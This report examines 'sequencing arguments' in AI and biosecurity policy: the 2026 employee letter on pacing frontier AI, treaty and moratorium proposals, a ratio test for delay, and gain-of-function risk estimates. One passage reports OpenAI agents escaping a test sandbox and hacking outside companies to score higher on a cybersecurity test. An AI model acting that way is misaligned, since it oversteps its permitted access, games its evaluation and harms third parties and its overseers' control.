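# When should institutions come before research? Sequencing arguments in AI strategy

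## What a sequencing argument is

A sequencing argument is the claim that a line of research will do harm unless a specific institution, such as a treaty, a regulator or a safety standard, exists first. Scientists and governments have made such arguments about nuclear tests, genetic engineering and dangerous viruses, and they now make them about artificial intelligence.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 people had signed by the next day. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that development might then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those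 tools.

To turn this into a sequencing argument, one must add that the automation of AI research should wait until the tools exist. The usual reply is that the tools will not be developed without the research. Engineers can hardly design controls for systems that nobody has built, and governments rarely spend much effort on a danger they have not yet seen. The claim and the reply can both be true, because a kind of research may be dangerous without an institution that only that research can bring about. In that case, repeating the claim or the reply does not settle whether the research or the institution should come first.

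### What the July signers asked for

The signers did not take that further step together. They wanted tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if the need arises. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out on the day that they had not asked anyone to pause or slow down now. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly argued to the White House for building the tools and leaving the government the option of using them.

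Signers differed on whether a slowdown was needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down the race if they are to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but wanted a plan for how to carry one out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thought the letter's wording was clever because people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. A CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), fits Gao's view but not Ball's.

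The number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August, when Simon Willison (2026) noted it on his blog. Mowshowitz quoted a count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most staff did not sign, but the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. This is decent evidence that many senior people in the field think the danger is near. It is little evidence about whether waiting would help, because the signers took no common view on that.

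### The basic terms

In this report, research means any organised work to find out something new or to make something new possible. This includes running a virology experiment and training or testing an AI model, but not selling a product. An institution is any lasting arrangement that shapes what people may do, such as a treaty, a regulator, or a rule that a profession enforces on its members. The term also covers the capacity behind such rules, for example inspectors who know what to look for.

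The prior condition is the institution, rule or capacity that proponents of the argument think must exist before the research begins or continues. The release condition is the stated test that, once passed, allows the research to go ahead. For a laboratory, the prior condition might be a competent safety inspectorate, and the release condition a certificate that the inspectors sign after a visit.

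A sequencing argument can easily state a prior condition and then attach a release condition that belongs to something else. For example, in the geo-engineering guidance in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate Change and Biodiversity*, governments cited the absence of effective global mechanisms for controlling geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). They then called for no activities that may affect biodiversity "until there is an adequate scientific basis" and appropriate consideration of the risks. A country that had the evidence and had reviewed the risks could therefore claim to have met the release condition while the world still lacked the control mechanism whose absence was the reason for waiting.

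A moratorium is a temporary halt to a kind of research that researchers adopt voluntarily or a government imposes. It is one way to act on a sequencing argument. A funder who holds back grants, or a licensing office that approves a few projects at a time, may be acting on the same argument in a less restrictive way.

### Positions that resemble it

Supporters of a permanent ban think no institution would make the research acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, instead calls for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its signers would lift the prohibition only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would measure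 the consensus or how broad it must be. If nobody can show that a condition has been met, the prohibition is permanent in practice, even if its supporters don't intend it to be.

A general wish to go slower is not a sequencing argument, because it sets no condition for going ahead. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman later told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Altman said what the extra time was for, but he named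 no condition that would show society had had enough of it. It would have been a sequencing argument if he had said that the next model should wait until hospitals and power companies had repaired a certain class of software flaw.

Other rules restrict how people use or publish results, but not the research itself. A journal applies such a rule when it prints a finding but withholds the method. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way. According to the European Commission, it does not cover research, development or prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as covering even the initial training of a model, though it sees a case that the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally. A rule that takes effect at market launch does nothing about harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke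 out.

A declaration can be a sequencing argument about one activity and only a rule on use for another. According to *Trust in Science*, a group writing in the journal *Science* in 2015 wanted to strongly discourage any clinical use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 on the human germline (the cells that pass genes on to children), but to encourage open laboratory research into how well it worked. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organising committee of an international summit that December similarly wanted basic research to proceed under oversight, but no heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and a consensus favoured it. This is a sequencing argument about the birth of edited children but not about laboratory work, which was going to supply the safety evidence. By treating the two separately,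 the scientists had already answered the usual reply to sequencing arguments.

### Why order can matter

The order of research and rules matters mainly because people can't always repair the damage afterwards. Nobody can unlearn a published method, and no government can recall an AI model once thousands of strangers have copied its files. Likewise, closing a laboratory does not contain a virus that has already escaped and spread. If people could always repair such damage, researchers could go ahead and governments could write rules once they saw what needed them.

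Institutions also tend to form more slowly than research moves. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The July signers feared that automation would widen this gap. One of them, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, expected new models to arrive every couple of weeks and significantly raise the stakes of misuse, and he worried that work on the risks would not keep up.

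These are reasons to consider the order, but they do not determine it. The order matters little if the results are harmless, the worst accident is small, or an institution could form in a few weeks. Waiting also has risks. The signers described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and a careful laboratory that stops may only leave the work to a careless one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

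David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known general statement of the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge called this later problem entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, until changing it means changing them as well.

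*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a related trap that Collingridge found in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow, so they build more supply. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast appears to have been right.

Each side in a sequencing dispute can cite half of Collingridge's dilemma, so the dilemma cannot settle the dispute. People who want the institution first point to entrenchment, while those who want the research first answer that a rule written in ignorance will probably miss the real harm.

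The dilemma also rests on assumptions that may fail in a given case. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identified three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to steer a technology. They noted that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This matters for AI, which is young judged by what it may become but rather old judged by the money and jobs that already depend on it. They also observed that he pictured control as something that outsiders, such as politicians, apply to a technology. Researchers can steer it too, and in July 2026 the people building AI asked for a way to slow it down.

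Collingridge responded to the dilemma by advising societies to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct. Mistakes should come to light quickly and take little to fix, and other options should stay open. That suggests a middle course between research first and institutions first, in which people do the research in small, reversible steps and build the rules alongside it. Where this works, the case for a strict order is weak. It works badly where a single result or accident is itself the harm. Liebert and Schmidt added that taking his criteria seriously could end the development of new technologies. Collingridge also counted competition between firms or states among the things that make a technology harder to correct, which is the situation the July signers described.

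### Terms for the AI cases

A frontier company is one that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples in 2026. Capability research extends what AI systems can do, for instance through better training methods or agents that can work unaided for longer. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting a system to act as its developers and users intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and testing. Some proposals, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "differential technological development", depend on distinguishing protective work from dangerous work.

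The two kinds of AI research are hard to separate, because progress in one can feed the other. Mowshowitz quoted a commenter, Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, would have changed nothing. Nick changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment and interpretability researchers he knew, and came to think that six extra months might decide the outcome. If he is right, capability research has made a pause more valuable, which is a difficulty both for people who think the pause should have come earlier and for those who think there should never be one.

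Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Automating AI research makes this possible, but progress keeps accelerating only if each generation improves the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Gao compared this runaway form, often called an intelligence explosion, to a nuclear chain reaction. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. If that is even roughly correct, an institution that takes three years to form could arrive after the explosion.

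The first step in judging a sequencing argument is to write it out, so that it is clear which premise would have to be false for the argument to fail. The next steps are to estimate the danger of doing the research before the institution exists, find out whether the institution depends on the research, and check who would go ahead while others wait. The last steps are to work out how long a wait is worth and to set release conditions that researchers can meet and that somebody has the authority to declare met.

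## Writing the argument out so that it can be tested

A complete sequencing argument can be stated in one sentence that specifies who should hold back which research, which institution must exist first, who has the authority to judge that it exists, and what harm is likely otherwise. In a dispute about virology, for example, a critic might argue that no laboratory should make bird flu spread more easily between mammals until the health ministry certifies that trained inspectors cover every laboratory that would do this work, because an escaped strain could start a pandemic.

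The sentence has five parts: the research, the harm, the prior condition, who must wait, and who decides that the condition is met. Writing them down lets an opponent dispute a specific part. She may think the experiment could not produce a strain that spreads, inspectors would not prevent an escape, or a laboratory abroad will do the work next month anyway. If a part is missing, nobody can test it, and supporters can fill it in differently each time someone objects.

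### Differential technological development

The idea that governments should care about the order in which technologies arrive comes mostly from Bostrom, who coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage and comments on it line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought nobody could fully enforce a ban on a technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories, and that a single breach could be fatal if the technology were a weapon that copies itself. But governments could still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. So he proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that protect people from other technologies. For instance,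 defences against self-copying nanoscale machines should be in place before many countries can build the machines.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. A ban, like a lock on a house, can be worth having even if it won't stop someone determined to get past it. He adds that public opposition to nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some reactor designs, without any law against them, by making them too expensive to develop.

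Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*, an introduction for newcomers, reprints the main passages. Scientists often object to funding cuts by arguing that someone will eventually develop any feasible technology. Bostrom replied that even if this is true, the cuts could still do good, because it also matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". He added that scientists almost never apply the objection to increases in their own funding, although it would also imply that the extra money is wasted, since others would do the work anyway.

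In most of Bostrom's examples, another technology should come first, whereas in a sequencing argument it is an institution. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technology to intellectual progress in general, so that it also covers, for example, understanding how an AI system forms goals before making the system more capable.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues made the idea more usable for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They start from one specific risk and look for technologies that raise or lower it. Those that lower it may be defensive, safety or substitute technologies. If the risk is a dangerous virus, a vaccine is a defensive technology, better laboratory containment is a safety technology, and a harmless strain that can be used in the same experiments is a substitute. The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology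 will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, so each case needs to be checked, and neither can be assumed for AI.

### Order, gradual progress and more time

People may want a technology to arrive later for different reasons, not all of which concern the order of events. A biologist may want companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA before cheap benchtop machines let anyone print it. She would not mind the machines arriving next year if the screening came first. Someone else may want progress to be gradual, because each small step gives people a chance to notice trouble, while one large jump may give them none. Others want more years because many useful efforts are under way and nobody can tell which will matter.

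These reasons call for different policies. A government that wants protection to arrive before the dangerous research can speed up the protection without slowing the research. If it wants progress to be gradual, it can require a pause after every large advance. If it wants more time, it has a reason to slow almost anything risky. Someone who says that research must wait for a treaty, and then defends the delay by listing other benefits the extra time might bring, has switched from an argument about order to an argument about time.

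### Telling dangerous from protective work

Nielsen's main criticism is that people often cannot tell which technologies are dangerous. A missile shield looks protective, but many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme would tempt the United States to strike first, since it would have less to fear from retaliation. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate another country, but it can also deter that country from attacking. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help governments control people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom himself listed some forms of geo-engineering as dangerous, while other people see them as a defence against climate change. Nielsen has found that well-informed people often say the answer in such cases is obvious, but disagree about what it is.

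Nielsen's most awkward example is superintelligence. In 2002 Bostrom, who introduced the idea of differential technological development, listed it among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could help people manage other dangers, especially nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now, and wonders whether the classification just depends on what people are worried about at the time. Several of the AI proposals below would halt the development of superintelligence.

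This is a strong objection to any plan to fund "protective technology" in general, but a weaker one to a sequencing argument that names one experiment and one harm, because that argument doesn't require classifying a whole field. Nielsen accepts that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials, and recommends that independent people with different backgrounds keep reassessing the rest.

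He also explains why some dangerous technologies need no sequencing argument. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. When harm falls quickly and visibly on customers, the market protects them afterwards. It does this badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on strangers. A good statement of the harm should therefore include who would suffer it and how soon they would know.

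### AI proposals from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer. He wanted researchers to keep revising its terms as they learned more. In March 2023 the signers of an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. These terms also appear in the findings of *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The companies and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted that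 request in a draft bill.

Both proposals rely on a date. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, so nobody needs the authority to declare the condition met. But a date arrives whether or not the institution has formed. If the companies had written only half of their protocols by September 2023, the six months would still have been over. The words "at least" allowed for a longer pause but left open who would decide on one.

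In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional AI safety treaty that specifies who would judge the risk. The treaty would have to include the United States and China, and it would cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each such model during its development. If they judged its risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make the developer pause.

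Compute is a convenient way to define the research because more of it tends to make models more capable, and the specialised chips that supply it are easier to find and count than ideas are. But Scholefield and colleagues left the institutes to set the threshold, and the earlier proposals in their review ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

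Their review shows that researchers disagree about the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that it is safe. The disagreement would matter less if the tests were good, but the UK's institute acknowledged in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe. If nobody can show that a model is either safe or dangerous, it goes ahead under Righetti's approach and waits under Miotti and Wasil's.

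Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose by far the strictest of these designs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They aim to describe how the prohibition in the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence could work in practice. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

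The draft also restricts research directly. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make small, legal training runs steadily more dangerous. They would also restrict research that endangers verification. For example, if somebody found a way to train large models on thousands of scattered home computers, the discovery might hurt nobody directly, but it would harm the institution because inspectors would no longer have a data centre to inspect.

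Scher and colleagues are unusually specific about who must wait. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years, so they want all countries to join. They are less specific about when the halt would end. It would last, potentially for decades, until "proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented", and a government would have to know which mitigations count as proper to apply that condition.

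| Proposal | Research | Harm | Prior condition | Who must wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's moratorium, 2021 | Work that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | Suffering in machines | None fixed in advance; runs to 2050 unless revised | Everyone | The calendar |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Serious risks to society, including loss of control | Shared safety protocols; at least six months | All key developers | The calendar; nobody named for an extension |
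| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Training above a compute threshold, level left open | Loss of control, other malfunctions, misuse | Audits that find no unacceptable risk | Developers in member states, including the US and China | AI safety institutes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | A range of harms up to human extinction | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Everyone, by implication | Nobody named |
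| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research that advances superintelligence or endangers verification | Extinction; also war and misuse | "Proper" mitigations in place | All countries | A council led by the US and China governs the agreement |

The first two columns are easiest to fill, and the last is hardest. The conditional treaty has the clearest judges, but they would have to rely on tests that can't yet settle the question. The Statement on Superintelligence has the most demanding condition and no judge, though its brevity probably helped it attract signatures.

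### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It contains a ban and a pause, but only the pause rests on a sequencing argument. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ban on building or deploying superintelligence would be permanent. It has no release condition, so even the consensus and public support that would satisfy the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence would not lift it unless Congress changed the law.

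The pause would apply immediately to work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and developers would then need a charter from the department. The release condition fits the prior condition, unlike in the UN guidance on geo-engineering. But staff and rules only show that the institution exists. A president could end the pause early by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

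Sanders had tried an even more formal condition in March 2026, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that ensured public safety and prosperity and "expressly terminates the moratorium". Everybody would know when Congress had passed such a law, but Congress itself would judge whether the law ensured safety and prosperity, and it could repeal the moratorium at any time.

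The Act's sponsors had more trouble defining the research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported the definition as a system that exceeds human ability. An AI that only matched human performance would fall under the earlier wording but not the later one. Both versions also included a system able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment.

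The bill would also outlaw any system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors had said in their own press release that current models automate research. He cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in the research. He wrote that people could argue about whether a doubling is "great" acceleration, but that the word "automate" is harder to dispute. If he is right, few of the most advanced systems would be allowed when the pause ended, because the ban would still cover them until developers removed the traits.

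The requirement to wait would bind people under American law, and the Act would direct the new department to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry and elsewhere opposed a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In November he suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, to apply until there is "better control". That is also a sequencing argument, but we can't tell when its condition has been met without knowing what better control consists of.

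### The ratio test

Writing an argument out does not make it correct. Even if a supporter has filled in all five parts and everyone agrees on what they mean, waiting might leave the world no safer. A simple calculation with invented numbers can show why.

Let d be the chance that the research causes a disaster in any one year, counting everyone who does it. Let q be the chance that the protective institution forms in any one year. Assume both chances stay constant, disaster and protection never come in the same year, and the institution, once it exists, prevents the disaster completely. Each year then ends in disaster with probability d, in protection with probability q, or in neither with probability 1 − d − q. If neither happens, the next year starts from the same position.

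Disaster comes first if it strikes in year one, or if nothing happens in year one and it strikes in year two, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives:

d + (1 − d − q)d + (1 − d − q)²d + … = d/(d + q)

The fraction depends only on the ratio of d to q, so it stays the same if both fall by half. Delaying the research therefore lowers the chance that disaster comes first only if it lowers d/q. This condition is the ratio test.

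| Choice | Yearly danger, d | Yearly chance of protection, q | Chance that disaster comes first | Average time until either happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 9 years |
| Wait, and the institution slows as much as the danger | 0.5% | 5% | 9.1% | 18 years |
| Wait, and the institution slows more than the danger | 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 40 years |
| Wait, and the institution slows less than the danger | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 20 years |

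If waiting halves both d and q, each year is half as dangerous but there are twice as many dangerous years, so the two effects cancel out. If d halves but q drops to 2%, waiting more than doubles the chance of disaster. Waiting helps only if q stays above 5% when d is 0.5%, or above 1% when d is 0.1%.

People who want the institution first usually argue about d, and their critics usually reply with a claim about q. Some research affects q without adding much to d, such as the work that Scher and colleagues would restrict because it endangers verification.

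Since d includes the danger from every group, a careful group can reduce only its own share. Suppose the group causes a tenth of the danger, so its withdrawal lowers d from 1% to 0.9%. If the institution also loses the group's expertise and q therefore falls from 10% to 8%, the chance that disaster comes first rises from 9.1% to 10.1%.

The formula's result depends on its assumptions. In AI the yearly danger probably grows as systems become more capable, and formal models of optimal delay allow for such changes. If the institution depends on the research, the danger and the institution may both advance at the pace of the research, and a slowdown would only spread the same risk over more years. If diplomats can make progress while researchers wait, a slowdown gives them time to get ahead. An institution that protects people only partly would leave some danger after it formed, so the true chance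 of disaster would be higher than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out the harm done by delay. In the most favourable case in the table, the research is delayed by about 20 years on average, and people go without whatever medicines or other benefits it would have produced.

Applying the test to a real dispute requires rough values for d and q and some idea of how each would change during a delay. Gain-of-function research provides evidence on how well anyone can estimate d, and the nuclear test ban provides evidence on whether q depends on the research. The history of nuclear and biological weapons bears on how much of the danger remains when one side stops and others continue.

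## Estimating the danger of going first: gain-of-function research

Scientists have argued since 2011 about d, the yearly chance of disaster, for a small group of virus experiments. Researchers or the US government have halted such work three times since then, each time for a different reason and with a different condition for restarting.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Biologists do this routinely, mostly without danger to anyone. The dispute is about the few experiments that could produce a microbe likely to spread well among people and make many of them seriously ill. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) calls such a microbe a potential pandemic pathogen.

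### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely passed between people. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo looked for genetic changes that would let it spread between mammals, so that people who monitor wild viruses would know what to watch for. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both projects. Both teams made versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do.

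Fouchier presented his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that every mutation in his virus already existed in some wild strain, though no wild strain had all of them. The result could therefore serve as a warning that wild strains were already partway to such a virus, or as a recipe for someone who wanted to make one. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the papers. It changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised versions, over the objections of one member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm. Both papers appeared that year.

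In January 2012 flu researchers from several countries announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says that the pause lasted more than eight months, and that the researchers did not formally end it until January 2013. At first the condition for restarting was a date, and the researchers themselves judged whether to keep to it. When the date came, governments were still discussing what rules to apply, so the researchers kept waiting. They eventually declared that work could restart in countries that had settled their rules, and that colleagues elsewhere, including in the United States, should hold off. This condition was better than the date because it referred to the institutions people had wanted in the first place.

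### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014, after a summer of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) quotes the terms. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between them through the air. It did not cover tests on natural strains unless researchers expected those tests to have the same effect. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH identified 18 of its projects that might fit the terms.

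The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on the research, after a public deliberation led by the biosecurity board and the National Academy of Sciences. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause but wanted it to last until there was a rigorous, objective and credible process for assessing risk. A weak policy would have met the government's condition but not theirs. The government would also decide whether its own condition had been met, and it had an interest in the outcome because it was the main funder of the work.

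### Estimating the risk from accident records

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that years of debate without numbers had got nowhere and that somebody should quantify the risk. They made a rough calculation for experiments that make bird flu spread more easily, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

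They took the first number from American records of select agents, a list of dangerous microbes and toxins that laboratories must register. Workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories (the second-highest of four levels of containment) had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the chance of worldwide spread they used a range of 5% to 60% from simple models. A more detailed simulation had given 10% to 20%. The chance of causing a pandemic is then:

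0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year, at the low end

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year, at the high end

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill between 1% of those infected, if the virus had become much milder, and 60%, the rate among known human cases of H5N1. This gives:

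24% × 7 billion × 1% = 17 million deaths

38% × 7 billion × 60% = 1.6 billion deaths

Their paper prints the range of deaths as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure is probably a misprint for 20 million, since their later results only make sense with 20 million. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the deaths gives an average of about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. Nearly all laboratory-years would cause no deaths, and the average comes from the very few that would cause a catastrophe.

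They repeated the exercise with records from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, which leads to an average of roughly 10,000 to 10 million deaths per worker-year. In the first set of records, four infections occurred in about 70,000 person-years of access to select agents, a rate per person about 165 times lower. This may be partly because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time in it. The choice of records can therefore change the estimate a great deal, even before anyone makes an assumption about flu.

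### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these figures described an average laboratory, not his. Staff at Erasmus handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, through fitted gloves, and worked in pairs when handling animals. All were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they took antiviral drugs and went into quarantine.

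He began with the same select-agent records but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore put the rate of viral infections at less than one in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced it for each protective measure:

1 in 70,000 × 0.1 (cabinets, training and equipment) × 0.35 (vaccination) × 0.2 (antiviral drugs) = 1 in 10 million

Ten people had access to the facility, so he expected less than one infection in a million years. He started from the same 5% to 60% for the chance of onward spread, and reduced that as well:

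60% × 0.01 (less virus shed) × 0.01 (quarantine) × 0.5 (a virus less transmissible than pandemic flu) = 0.003%

Together, the two results imply that an infection would spread from a team of ten to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. Fouchier called this risk negligible and noted that the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

The following table compares the two estimates at their high ends, for one laboratory with ten staff.

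| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Times lower | Basis for Fouchier's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting infection rate per year | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14 | No viral infections in the records |
| Cabinets, training, equipment | No reduction | Cut to a tenth | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination | No reduction | Cut by 65% | 3 | Trials in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No reduction | Cut by 80% | 5 | Studies of treated patients |
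| Starting chance of spread | 60% | 60% | 1 | Same models |
| Less virus shed | No reduction | Cut to a hundredth | 100 | Assumption drawn from shedding studies |
| Quarantine | No reduction | Cut to a hundredth | 100 | From about 100 contacts to one or none |
| Less transmissible virus | No reduction | Cut by half | 2 | Assumption drawn from ferret studies |
| Result per year | 0.12% | 1 in 33 billion | 40 million | |

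The two reductions, each a hundredfold, together account for a factor of 10,000, which is more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The records explain only a factor of 14. Fouchier also disputed the number of deaths, since a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly and be much milder in people, but the figure of 33 billion years does not reflect this objection.

### Which inputs hold up

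Fouchier was right that a general accident rate may not apply to a specialised laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already listed several reasons their figures might be too high, including better containment and vaccinated staff, as well as reasons they might be too low. For instance, the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other levels of containment, while the four infections came only from level 3.

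His starting rate is harder to defend. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that a record of no infections fits any true rate between zero and about three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used. They added that workers had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories in most countries report fewer infections than occur.

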